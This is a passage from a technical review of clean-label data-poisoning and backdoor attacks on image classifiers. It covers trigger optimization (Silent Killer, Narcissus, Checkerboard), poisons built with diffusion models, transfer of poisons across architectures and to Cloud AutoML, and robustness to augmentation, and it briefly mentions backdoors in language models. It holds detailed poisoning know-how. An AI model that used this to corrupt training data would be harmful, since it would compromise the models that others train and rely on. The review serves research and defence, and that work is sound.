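|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | up to 1,300 | 640 | 49% |

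Sleeper Agent used a poison budget of 0.05% on ImageNet and 1% on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet attack altered more images, about 640 compared with 500. Those images made up half of a class on ImageNet and a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10. To poison half of a dog breed's class, an attacker would have to supply half of the dataset's pictures of that breed.

Reducing the share of poisoned examples doesn't always weaken an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that small sets of poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor on their own produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger was the feature that mattered. The effect appeared in language models and an image classifier, but these were fine-tuning experiments and provide little evidence about training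 from scratch.

### Choosing a trigger the model already responds to

A backdoor attacker controls the trigger as well as the poisons. If $v$ is a pattern added to source-class images $x_1,\dots,x_K$, the full problem is

$$\min_{\delta,\,v}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(x_k+v;\theta^*(\delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

Sleeper Agent fixes an arbitrary trigger and optimizes only the perturbations $\delta$. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) optimizes the trigger first. It trains a surrogate on clean data, freezes the weights, and searches for a single pattern that makes the surrogate assign the adversarial label to as many source-class images as possible. This pattern, called a universal perturbation, can change each pixel value by at most 16.

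The second stage computes the poisons. Each one starts as an image from the adversarial label's class, with the trigger added to the image. Gradient matching then changes its pixels, using the same cosine loss as Sleeper Agent but without retraining the surrogate. The total change stays within the bound of 16.

To see what gradient matching contributes, Lederer and colleagues also ran the attack without the second stage, only adding the trigger to the poisons. Both versions altered 1% of the training images.

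| Attack success rate | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Small network, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | 82.4% | 96.3% | 94.1% | 78.7% |
| Trigger and gradient matching | 90.7% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% |

Matching raised the attack's average success rate by about five points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on handwritten digits, where the bound was 64. The digit experiment covered all 90 pairs of classes. Without matching, the attack succeeded only about a quarter of the time on some pairs, such as when it aimed to make the model read 3s as 1s. Lederer and colleagues suspect that the model recognized the poisoned digits so easily that it did not need the trigger. With matching, the average success rate was 97%, so at most three pairs could have had results that poor.

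Optimizing the trigger made a larger difference. In another test, Lederer and colleagues compared an optimized patch with an ordinary colourful one, both 8 × 8 pixels as in Sleeper Agent, using gradient matching on the same surrogates. The optimized patch raised success from 57% to 96% on ResNet-18, from 25% to 97% on VGG11 and from 15% to 42% on MobileNetV2. The full Sleeper Agent attack, with retraining, reaches 76% on MobileNetV2, so a better trigger doesn't always make up for a simpler method of computing poisons. Lederer and colleagues noticed that matching worked well when the trigger optimization had worked well, and the trigger optimization had gone badly on MobileNetV2.

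A universal perturbation can also fool unpoisoned models. The success rates in the tables include these cases, so they overstate the effect of the poisons. When Lederer and colleagues reduced the number of poisons, they plotted the trigger's effect on clean models as a baseline and reported that the attack still worked with 50 poisons. Their victim models, with 82–86% accuracy on ordinary images, were also less accurate than Sleeper Agent's.

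Evidence on larger images is limited. In a preliminary test on ten ImageNet classes, 185 poisons caused a ResNet-18 to classify 76% of shark images containing the trigger as "cock". This result covers only one pair of classes, and the poisons made up about 14% of the cock images.

### A trigger computed from one class

Adding an arbitrary trigger to correctly labelled images is usually a poor attack. A picture of a bird already contains plenty of evidence for the label "bird", so the model can fit the label without learning the trigger. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had to put such a trigger on about 70% of a CIFAR-10 class to get a success rate above 90%. Accuracy on ordinary images of that class then fell from 94% to around 85%, which a victim could notice.

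Narcissus instead uses a trigger that strengthens the evidence for the label. The attacker solves

$$v=\arg\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le 16}\;\sum_{x\in D_{\text{adv}}}\ell\big(f(x+v;\theta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

where $D_{\text{adv}}$ contains images from the class of the adversarial label and $\theta$ is the surrogate's weights. Silent Killer optimizes its trigger on source-class images, pushing them across a boundary between two classes. Narcissus makes birds look even more like birds to the surrogate. Zeng and colleagues argue that this direction depends mainly on the birds themselves and much less on where a particular model draws its boundaries.

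The attacker therefore needs only one class of the victim's data. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues pretrained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned it on the bird class for five epochs. They computed the trigger in 1,000 steps and added it to randomly chosen bird images. The attack reached 86% even without the fine-tuning.

| Training set | Poisons | Adversarial label | Narcissus | Sleeper Agent |
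|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | Bird | 97.36% | 6% |
| PubFig, faces of public figures | 3 | One celebrity | 99.89% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | Bullfrog | 85.81% | 4% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within half a percentage point of a clean model's. Narcissus's task in this comparison is also harder than Sleeper Agent's, because its success rate is measured on triggered images from every class except the target, while Sleeper Agent's is measured on a single source class.

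Narcissus is not a hidden-trigger attack, because every poison contains the trigger. At test time the attacker triples the trigger's strength, so pixel values can change by up to 48. Lederer and colleagues reran Narcissus with the trigger limited to 16 at test time as well. With 500 poisons, it succeeded 59% of the time on ResNet-18, 78% on VGG11 and 85% on MobileNetV2. Much of the original result on ResNet-18 evidently depends on the stronger trigger. The main tests also used only one adversarial label per dataset, with three runs each.

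### Starting from better images

An attacker who wants to keep the trigger out of the training data, or who has no trigger at all, can still choose which images to alter. Sleeper Agent picks those with the largest training gradients. *Wicked Oddities* (2024), which adds visible triggers to training images, similarly picks images that are hard to recognize as members of their class, so that the model has to rely more on the trigger.

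Souri, Bansal and colleagues generate new images instead, with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, a network predicts the noise $\eta$ in the current picture $x$. The attacker adjusts this prediction:

$$\hat\eta=\eta(x)+w_1\nabla_x\,\ell_{\text{class}}(\hat x_0)+w_2\nabla_x\,\mathcal{B}(\hat x_0)$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the current estimate of the finished picture. The first gradient steers it towards the poison's intended class, and the second lowers the gradient-matching loss $\mathcal{B}$. The weight $w_2$ is very small because a large one would spoil the picture or change its class. The attacker then runs the usual gradient matching, starting from the finished pictures, and keeps only the poisons with the lowest loss.

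The table compares this method with gradient matching on existing photographs, using Witches' Brew for single targets and Sleeper Agent for triggers. All tests used ResNet-18 and a bound of 16.

| Goal | Training set | Poisons | Existing photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target image | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0% | 30% |
| One target image | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20% | 70% |
| One target image | ImageNet | 50 | 0% | 50% |
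| One target image | ImageNet | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Hidden trigger | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 13% | 35% |
| Hidden trigger | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 29% | 48% |
| Hidden trigger | ImageNet | 100 | 3.5% | 14% |

The single-target ImageNet results are notable because 100 images are only about 8% of a class, whereas earlier attacks used half. With a bound of 8, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time with 50 poisons and 50% with 100. On CIFAR-10, the same bound reduced success much more, to 10% with 50 poisons. Each figure averages only ten cases, so the individual success rates are uncertain, but generated images did better in every comparison.

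The perturbation bound constrains poisons less here than in other attacks, because it limits only a poison's distance from a generated image, which need not resemble any existing photograph. Some generated birds, for instance, took on the colours of the target image. To check that the labels were still right, the researchers asked people to sort 500 generated and 500 real CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes. The participants chose the intended class for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the real ones, but they saw the generated images before gradient matching had altered them.

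This attacker also needs a diffusion model trained on data like the victim's and has to make many more poisons than the attack uses. The experiments don't separate the benefit of generating better images from the benefit of discarding the worst poisons.

### A trigger from a formula

Narcissus and Silent Killer both need a surrogate to compute the trigger. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derive one with no model and no data. They look for a fixed pattern $v$ that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation between images, which they measure by

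$$v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v,\qquad \|v\|_\infty\le 1$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixel values. The score is high when the pattern points in a direction in which ordinary images hardly vary.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Raising both by 1 gives a score of 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 2/0.1, or 20. Both patterns change the pixels by the same amount, but the second is far more unusual.

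The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, so the researchers replace its inverse with a simple model of smooth images, in which only horizontal and vertical neighbours are directly related. They also use the same pattern for all three colour channels. The score becomes

$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(v_i-v_j)^2+\beta\sum_i v_i^2$$

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Each squared difference is at most 4, and it reaches 4 when one pixel is +1 and its neighbour is −1. A checkerboard does this for every pair at once, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants are. The attacker multiplies it by the perturbation bound and adds it to a few images from the class of the adversarial label.

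Other theoretical work supports the choice of direction. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that the best trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily weak trigger along it can succeed. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about direction, but finds that if the trigger is made too strong during training, the model learns it less well. Once the model can easily tell the poisoned examples apart, the loss provides almost no gradient for learning the trigger further.

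Checkerboard reached an attack success rate of 95.72% on ResNet-18 with 20 poisons on CIFAR-10 and a bound of 10. With a single poison, the rate was 74.41%. Clean models gave the adversarial label to at most 5.2% of triggered images, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoning. The attack success rate averaged 93% over all ten adversarial labels.

It is surprising that one image among 50,000 can have this effect, but the result has a theoretical precedent. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that one poison can be enough in linear models and simple fully connected networks, under stated conditions. The proof doesn't cover the convolutional networks that Yang, Huang and colleagues attacked.

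Larger images needed many more poisons. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Checkerboard had a success rate of 84% with 520 poisons and a bound of 16, but 59% with 460 poisons. The 520 poisons were 0.4% of the training set and 40% of the poisoned class. Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were also harder to attack, and 20 poisons gave a success rate of only 36% on one of them.

The formula doesn't fully explain why the pattern works. Yang, Huang and colleagues compared several triggers with the same 20 poisons and the same strength:

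| Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Pattern from measured covariance, separate colour channels | 10.23% |
| Pattern from measured covariance, same in all channels | 93.48% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 33.93% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

The second pattern's colour channels could differ, which gave it more freedom than the third to raise the original score, but it barely worked. Horizontal and vertical stripes have equal scores under the simplified formula, but their success rates differ by 26 points. Standing out from natural variation evidently helps, but how readily a network learns that kind of pattern also matters.

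### How fair the comparison is

Yang, Huang and colleagues report that Checkerboard outperformed every earlier pixel-bounded clean-label attack they tested, on all four datasets. With 20 poisons and a pixel bound of 10 on CIFAR-10, the best of the earlier attacks reached 10%, while Narcissus and Sleeper Agent stayed below 1%. This is strong evidence about that setting, but most of the earlier attacks were designed for far larger budgets. In a second test, with 500 poisons for every attack and the published settings for each earlier one, Checkerboard reached 100%, but several others exceeded 90%. One of them, at 92.5%, uses a plain wave pattern with no optimization.

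Narcissus reached only 50% in the second test, although Zeng and colleagues had reported 97% with a twentieth of the poisons. A weaker trigger at test time could explain this, as it probably does for Lederer and colleagues' 59%. It doesn't easily explain the first test, in which Narcissus stayed below 1% even when the researchers strengthened its trigger from 10 to 15. Zeng and colleagues had measured about 31% with 25 poisons and a bound of 2. The adversarial label was bird in one study and aeroplane in the other. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither figure is a safe guide to how well Narcissus works.

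The comparison also leaves out Silent Killer and the attack with generated images. The table lists all five attacks, with each paper's own results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Poisons | Bound for poisons | Change at test time | Trigger in the poisons? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 16 | Visible 8 × 8 patch | No | 85% |
| Generated images | 50 | 16, from the generated image | Visible 8 × 8 patch | No | 48% |
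| Silent Killer | 500 | 16 | Whole image, up to 16 | Yes, at the start of matching | 91% |
| Narcissus | 25 | 16 | Whole image, up to 48 | Yes | 97% |
| Checkerboard | 20 | 10 | Whole image, up to 10 | Yes | 96% |

The two attacks that need the fewest poisons both put the trigger directly into the training data, so the model only has to learn to associate a pattern it has seen with a label. A hidden-trigger attack has to create the same association using images that never contain the pattern, and Sleeper Agent's results at small budgets suggest that this is much harder. But a defender can't find a hidden trigger by looking for a pattern the poisons share.

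Checkerboard is the least conspicuous of the five in both training and test images, judging by the size of the pixel changes. With the poisons bounded at 4, it still reached 96% when the attacker used a strength of 10 at test time. But the pattern alternates at every pixel across the whole picture, so the attacker has to edit the image file. Someone who wants to fool a camera with a patch or a pair of sunglasses needs a trigger that can exist in the scene, and computing the poisons still helps with such triggers.

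In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) optimized poisons for a trigger fixed in advance. They treated the attack as a bilevel problem and approximated the victim's training with a neural tangent kernel, which describes how very wide networks learn. In one example, their attack reached 90% success with a tenth as many poisons as a standard attack needed. They don't present the attack as clean-label, so the reduction may be smaller when every label has to stay correct.

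Better triggers don't help an attacker who can't alter the test image, such as one who needs a particular bag to pass a luggage scanner as it is. The poisons alone must cause the misclassification. For this goal, the smallest budgets that have worked with any regularity on networks trained from scratch are 25 to 50 generated images on CIFAR-10 and 50 to 100 on ImageNet.

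## Transfer to unknown architectures

Most of the success rates so far come from attackers who knew the victim's architecture and lacked only the details of its training run. An outsider who posts altered pictures on the web usually knows neither. The attacker must then compute the poisons on one kind of network and rely on them to work on another, which researchers call transfer. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the architecture to measure the strongest possible threat, and they note that attacks perform far worse without this knowledge.

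### What has to carry over

An attacker can't compare the gradients of two architectures directly. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and ResNet-50 about 24 million, so their gradients have different lengths, and no entry in one corresponds to a particular entry in the other. But both networks can compare the same two images. For a network $m$, let

$$k_m(x)=\big\langle \nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_m(x),y),\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_m(x_t),y_{\text{adv}})\big\rangle$$

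This is the inner product of the gradient for a training image $x$ and the adversarial gradient, both computed in that network. It is a single number regardless of how many weights the network has. When it is positive, a small training step on $x$ lowers the attacker's loss in that network.

The attacker changes the pixels to raise this number in the surrogate $s$. The attack transfers if the same changes also raise it in the victim model $v$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

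$$k_v(x+\delta)-k_v(x)\;\approx\;\langle\nabla_x k_v(x),\,\delta\rangle$$

The gradient on the right has one entry per pixel value, so it has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image regardless of the architecture. If the attacker moves the pixels along the surrogate's pixel gradient $\nabla_x k_s$, the victim's value of $k$ rises when the two networks' pixel gradients have a positive inner product. The published attacks use the cosine and signed steps, which complicates the formula, but they also depend on the two networks responding similarly to pixel changes.

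Geiping and colleagues support this view by citing earlier research on altered test images. That research found that the alignment between two models' gradients determines how much strength an attack loses when it moves from one to the other. But the attacker can make only small pixel changes, and some of the most effective ones may depend on details of the surrogate's layers.

### Why several surrogates help

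With $K$ surrogates, the attacker can lower the average of their matching losses:

$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathcal{B}_j(\delta)$$

Each loss compares gradients within one network, so the surrogates can have different architectures. Averaging the losses favours pixel changes that work across all the surrogates, much as averaging over triggered images favours the trigger over the details of any one image.

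But networks of the same architecture may share quirks, and averaging over more copies doesn't remove those. Suppose each network's pixel gradient is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one of length 1 that all networks share, one of length 2 that networks of the same architecture share, and one of length 2 that is specific to a single training run. The attacker moves the pixels by one unit along the surrogates' average gradient. The table gives the resulting rise in $k_v$ for a newly trained victim.

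| Surrogates | Victim's architecture among the surrogates | Victim's architecture not among them |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Four networks of one architecture | 2.04 | 0.41 |
| Two networks of each of three architectures | 1.35 | 0.58 |

Adding surrogates of the same architecture to an ensemble mainly helps the attack against that architecture. A mixed ensemble is somewhat weaker there, but it works better on architectures outside the ensemble and much better on each one it adds. MetaPoison's 24 surrogates all share one architecture, so they mainly make the attack robust to differences between training runs.

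### Tests between convolutional networks

Huang and Geiping ran the first of these tests on networks trained from scratch, in 2020. They computed poisons on a six-layer network, VGG13 (an older design with a plain stack of convolutional layers) and ResNet20, then trained victims of each architecture on them. The poisons were altered dog images, the targets were ten bird images, and the budget was 1%. The poisons transferred in every direction, but some transferred better than others. Those from ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures, while those from VGG13 worked far less well on ResNet20 than ResNet20's did on VGG13.

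Huang and Geiping suggest that batch normalization in ResNet20, which VGG13 lacks, may have kept the poisons from overfitting. They advise an attacker to use the strongest architecture available. But the experiment covers only three architectures, so it can't separate the effect of batch normalization from the many other differences between ResNet20 and VGG13. Adding batch normalization to VGG13 would have tested the explanation directly.

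Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on the benchmark of 100 fixed cases, with a perturbation bound of 8 and a 1% budget.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victims | MobileNet-V2 victims | VGG11 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 lost little of their effect on MobileNet-V2, which Geiping and colleagues describe as similar, but lost most of it on VGG11. Adding three more copies of ResNet-18 to the surrogates may have raised the success rate against ResNet-18 itself, although a ten-point difference over 100 trials could be chance. The success rate against VGG11 rose only when the surrogates included VGG11, as the simplified model would predict.

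The attacker had included the victim's design, so the 35% is not a result for an unknown architecture. It shows that one set of poisons can work on several architectures, which is useful to an attacker who can list the likely candidates. Including MobileNet-V2 hardly improved the attack on it. Perhaps the ResNet-18 poisons already came close to what the attack can achieve on MobileNet-V2 at this bound, but the table has no result for poisons computed on MobileNet-V2 alone.

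Geiping and colleagues also tested transfer on ImageNet, with a 0.1% budget and a bound of 16. Poisons computed on one pretrained network could cause the chosen mistake in networks of other designs. Each success rate is based on ten runs.

Average success rates can obscure large differences between targets on other architectures too. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison of easy and hard images on VGG13, with bird as the adversarial label. Gradient matching succeeded in 22% of trials on the images that clean models learned most reliably and in every trial on those they learned least reliably. An attacker who can choose the target might therefore offset some of the loss in transfer, provided the same images are vulnerable on both networks.

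### Transfer of a hidden trigger

Souri and colleagues carried out similar tests of Sleeper Agent in 2021, with a bound of 16 and a 1% budget.

| Surrogates | Surrogate retraining | ResNet-18 victims | MobileNet-V2 victims | VGG11 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | Four rounds | – | 29% | 32% |
| MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-34, four networks | None | 70% | – | 46% |
| The two architectures other than the victim's, four networks | None | 63% | 42% | 55% |
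| All three architectures, six networks | None | 68% | 67% | 85% |

Poisons crafted on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on the other two architectures, compared with 85% on new ResNet-18s. Ensembles of mixed surrogates that left out the victim's architecture averaged 54%, recovering much of the lost success without knowledge of the victim's design. Ensembles that included the victim's architecture averaged just over 73%.

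The benefit of the ensemble may be larger than this comparison suggests, because the single surrogate had four rounds of retraining and the ensembles had none. Retraining adds more than 20 points when the attacker knows the architecture. But it may instead hurt transfer by fitting the poisons more closely to one architecture. Testing a single ResNet-18 without retraining would have separated the effect of the ensemble from that of retraining.

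The 70% for ResNet-18 is the least convincing example of transfer to an unknown network, since ResNet-34 is a deeper version of the same design. The 63% in the next row is more convincing because the four surrogates were MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 networks. It equals the 63% that one ResNet-18 surrogate reached on ResNet-18 victims without retraining.

Souri and colleagues also computed poisons on VGG11 alone, to imitate an attacker whose network is weaker than the victim's. Those poisons reached 57% on ResNet-18, while poisons from ResNet-18 reached only 32% on VGG11. Huang and Geiping had instead found that poisons transferred better from a ResNet to a VGG network than from VGG to ResNet. The studies used different attacks and different members of each family, but together they undermine the advice that the stronger architecture makes the better surrogate. ResNet-18 may be easier to poison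 than VGG11 when the surrogate has a different design.

### Google's Cloud AutoML

In 2020, two teams tested their poisons on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers on customers' data without revealing the architecture or training procedure.

Using poisons computed on ResNet20, Huang and Geiping had the service train 20 models on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, two for each of ten target birds. At a budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. This is only a handful of successes, so the true rate is very uncertain. The observed rate is also far below the 70% that ResNet20 poisons achieved on the researchers' own networks at a 1% budget.

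Geiping and colleagues tested one ImageNet case, the otter meant to pass for a Labrador. They used a ResNet-18 surrogate, a 0.1% budget and a bound of 32, twice the largest bound in their other ImageNet tests. "Labrador retriever" was among the model's five most likely labels for the otter in all five runs, but it came first in only one, which is the only success by the usual definition. They give no figure for a clean model, which might also have ranked a brown dog fairly high among 1,000 labels for an otter.

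These results show that poisons can work on a system whose design the attacker doesn't know. The results are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and the ImageNet attack needed larger pixel changes than most clean-label attacks allow.

### Ownership marks as a test of transfer

Data Taggants (Bouaziz et al., ICLR 2025), which mark ownership of a dataset, provide a broader test of transfer because the dataset's owner can't know what network someone else will train on the images. The owner queries a suspect model with key images, each with an assigned label, and counts a hit when that label is among the model's most likely ones.

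Random labels make it possible to calculate how often an innocent model would pass. If there are $C$ classes and the owner checks the model's top $k$ labels for each of $K$ keys, the chance of at least $m$ hits is

$$P(Z\ge m)=\sum_{z=m}^{K}\binom{K}{z}\Big(\frac kC\Big)^{z}\Big(1-\frac kC\Big)^{K-z}$$

With ten keys and the top ten of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, a model not trained on the marked data has a 9.6% chance of at least one hit, a 0.43% chance of at least two and about a 0.01% chance of at least three. Three hits are therefore good evidence that a model was trained on the marked data, but one is weak evidence.

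In their hardest test, Bouaziz and colleagues varied the architecture and the training recipe together. The owner's surrogate trained with simple flips and crops, while the victims trained for 100 epochs with a modern recipe that also blends pairs of images and changes their colours. Surrogates and victims both included ResNets, which are convolutional, and DeiT models, which are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

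The table gives the share of keys whose assigned label was among the victim's top ten. Each figure is an average over four victim models, and a range covers the family's other two sizes.

| Victim | Surrogate of the same architecture | Surrogate of another size in the family | Surrogate from the other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-medium | 47.5% | 52.5–60% | 10% |
| DeiT-small | 32.5% | 22.5–37.5% | 10% |
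| DeiT-tiny | 12.5% | 10–12.5% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.5% | 12.5–15% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 30% | 52.5–62.5% | 10% |
| ResNet-18 | 55% | 22.5–55% | 10% |

The right baseline here is the same-architecture column, because the change of recipe alone lowers the results. DeiT-small reached 87.5% when owner and victim used the same modern recipe, but only 32.5% when the recipe changed and the architecture did not.

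Within a family, knowing the victim's exact size gave no consistent advantage. Marks made with DeiT-tiny (5.5 million weights) worked about as well on DeiT-medium (37 million) as marks made with DeiT-medium itself, so the number of weights is evidently not the main obstacle to transfer. ResNet-50 was the only victim for which the matching surrogate was clearly the best on average, and results varied widely across its four models.

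The victim model mattered at least as much as the surrogate. The marks had a stronger effect on larger DeiT models than on smaller ones, but among ResNets they generally had a stronger effect on the smaller models. They had little effect on DeiT-tiny even when computed on its own architecture, so its 7.5% with a ResNet surrogate is weak evidence about transfer.

### Does anything cross from one family to the other?

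The results between families are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, although they are well above the 1% expected by chance. In four of the six pairings, every victim model had exactly one hit among ten keys. Bouaziz and colleagues combined the four models' results with a standard method and obtained a probability of about 1.6% for these pairings. That method treats the models as independent tests, but all four were tested on the same keys. If clean networks happen to favour the assigned label for one of those noise images, all four models will score one hit, and together they will provide little more evidence than a single model.

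In another experiment, they marked the data more simply, by blending the keys faintly into existing images. At the smallest budget, this altered about 13 images, roughly one per key, and again all four models had exactly one hit. It is hard to see how one faint overlay among 1.28 million images could teach a model a label so reliably, so a coincidence between a key and its label seems more likely.

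The choice of keys could also have raised the chance of such a coincidence. The owner generates 20 keys and keeps the ten with the best matching loss, which may be the ones whose labels a clean model is already likely to predict. In the worst case, this would raise the chance of at least one hit from 9.6% to 18%. Neither problem undermines the results within a family, where many models had five or six hits. Bouaziz and colleagues call the results between families less conclusive. Testing clean models on the same keys would show how much of the effect is due to the poisoning.

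### From marks to attacks

An attacker who needed the victim model to rank the assigned label first would have succeeded on at most 10% of the keys, on average, in every pairing of surrogate and victim.

Noise images may also be easier to mark than real photographs. When Bouaziz and colleagues trained DeiT-small for 800 epochs instead of 100, with the same architecture and recipe on both sides, the assigned label was among the top ten predictions for 85% of the noise keys. With ordinary test images as keys, the figure fell from 27.5% after 100 epochs to zero after 800. A targeted attack is more like marking ordinary images, so the fact that the marks work within a family is not evidence that targeted attacks would transfer equally well.

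Later papers on the method provide less evidence about transfer to unknown architectures. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* reports very reliable detection on a sound-classifying transformer at a 1% budget, but the owner's model and the suspect model had the same architecture and differed only in their random initialization. In their work on language models, Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the owner knows the architecture and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

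Some of the difficulty with transformers may be unrelated to the surrogate. The Checkerboard attack needs no surrogate, yet it was also much less successful on a vision transformer than on ResNet-18. If a victim learns slowly from a small number of poisons, even a surrogate with exactly the right architecture may not be enough.

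## Data augmentation, new training runs and changed settings

Even a victim with the surrogate's architecture rarely trains on a poison exactly as the attacker saved it. In the usual CIFAR-10 recipe, the training software pads each side of an image with four blank pixels, cuts out a random 32 × 32 square and mirrors it half the time, so each image has 162 possible versions. Over 40 epochs, a given poison has about a 22% chance of appearing in its original form at least once.

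Shifting or mirroring a poisoned image can change the perturbation's effect, even though the perturbation moves with the picture. This is because many network layers skip positions to shrink the image, and their filters aren't symmetrical. In a simplified case, a layer reads only every second pixel in a row, and the attacker has raised those pixels by 16 and lowered the ones between them by 16. If the picture moves by one pixel, the layer reads a decrease of 16 everywhere instead of the increase the attacker planned.

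### Optimizing through the augmentation

Geiping and colleagues apply the same kinds of transformation while computing the poisons. Let $T$ stand for a random choice of shifts, crops and flips, and $\mathcal{B}(\delta;T)$ for the matching loss on the transformed poisons. The attacker then minimizes an average:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{B}(\delta;T)\big]$$

Each optimization step draws new transformations and differentiates the loss back through them to the stored pixels. This works because bilinear interpolation makes each transformed pixel a weighted average of up to four neighbouring pixels in the original. If the image shifts sideways by half a pixel, each new pixel is the mean of two old ones, and each of those receives half of the new pixel's gradient. A flip sends the gradient to the mirrored position. Over many steps, pixel changes that help under most shifts build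 up, while those that help under only one tend to cancel out.

Geiping and colleagues tested this differentiable augmentation on ResNet-18 in 2020, with a 1% budget and a bound of 16.

| Surrogates | Attacker simulates augmentation | Victim augments | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.5% | 12.27 |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25% | 6.14 |

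Ordinary crops and flips stopped two-thirds of the attacks. Simulating these augmentations while crafting the poisons restored most of the lost attack success, and this gain is large enough to stand out despite the wide margins of error.

Eight surrogates without simulated augmentation reached 78.75%. The table lists the victims in that test as trained without augmentation, which would mean eight surrogates did worse than one. The listing is probably a mistake, since Geiping and colleagues conclude that differentiable augmentation can replace a large ensemble. If the victims did augment, the result suggests that poisons that work across several networks also tend to tolerate small shifts.

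That would help explain an earlier result from Huang and Geiping. They computed MetaPoison's poisons without augmentation and found, to their surprise, that crops and flips reduced the poisons' success somewhat but not substantially. Using 24 surrogates may have made MetaPoison's poisons more robust to augmentation than a single surrogate would have.

### Other changes to the victim's training

Huang and Geiping also changed the victim's learning rate, batch size and regularization. They computed the poisons with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no regularization, then trained 30 victims for each of ten target birds. Large changes to the learning rate or batch size weakened the attack somewhat, but the poisons were otherwise robust. However, the surrogates and victims still had the same six-layer architecture.

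A victim may also collect only part of the data. Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the ImageNet training set, clean images and poisons alike, and the attack succeeded in all five runs. With 70% removed, it succeeded in three of five. When the surrogate had also trained on only a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four runs with half removed and three with 70% removed. Random removal leaves the share of poisons roughly unchanged, so these tests are weak evidence about a victim who happens to miss mainly the poisons. Five runs are also too few to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 100% one with any confidence.

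### How earlier attacks fared in a common test

By 2020, researchers had reported high success rates from experiments that differed in architecture, optimizer, perturbation bound and choice of targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four of these experiments in one program, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. For each of 100 trials, they randomly drew a target, a class to poison and the images to alter. When the victim started from a pretrained network, they also picked that network from ten, each trained from a different random initialization.

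| Attack success rate | Original set-up | Augmentation, normalization and SGD | ResNet-18 victim | Bound of 8 | Pretrained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 92% | 51% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| Clean-label backdoor with a visible patch | 86% | 1% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger feature collision | 69% | 11% | 18% | 59% | 25% |

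Normalization rescales the pixel values, and SGD is gradient descent on small random batches, here with momentum. In the last column, the network learned its features from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The original fine-tuning experiments used the same images for both stages. Convex Polytope already used ResNet-18, so its entry in the third column repeats the one in the first. The paper's main text gives 19.09% instead of 12% for Convex Polytope with augmentation and SGD.

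Every attack except Convex Polytope fell below 20% after at least two of the four changes, but the reason is less clear. For the three attacks on pretrained networks, the researchers added augmentation to the pretraining, so the drop shows that these attacks depended on a particular kind of feature extractor, not that crops had displaced the perturbations. For the patch attack, they trained the victim networks from scratch with the patch in one corner of the images, so crops and flips could have interfered with it directly.

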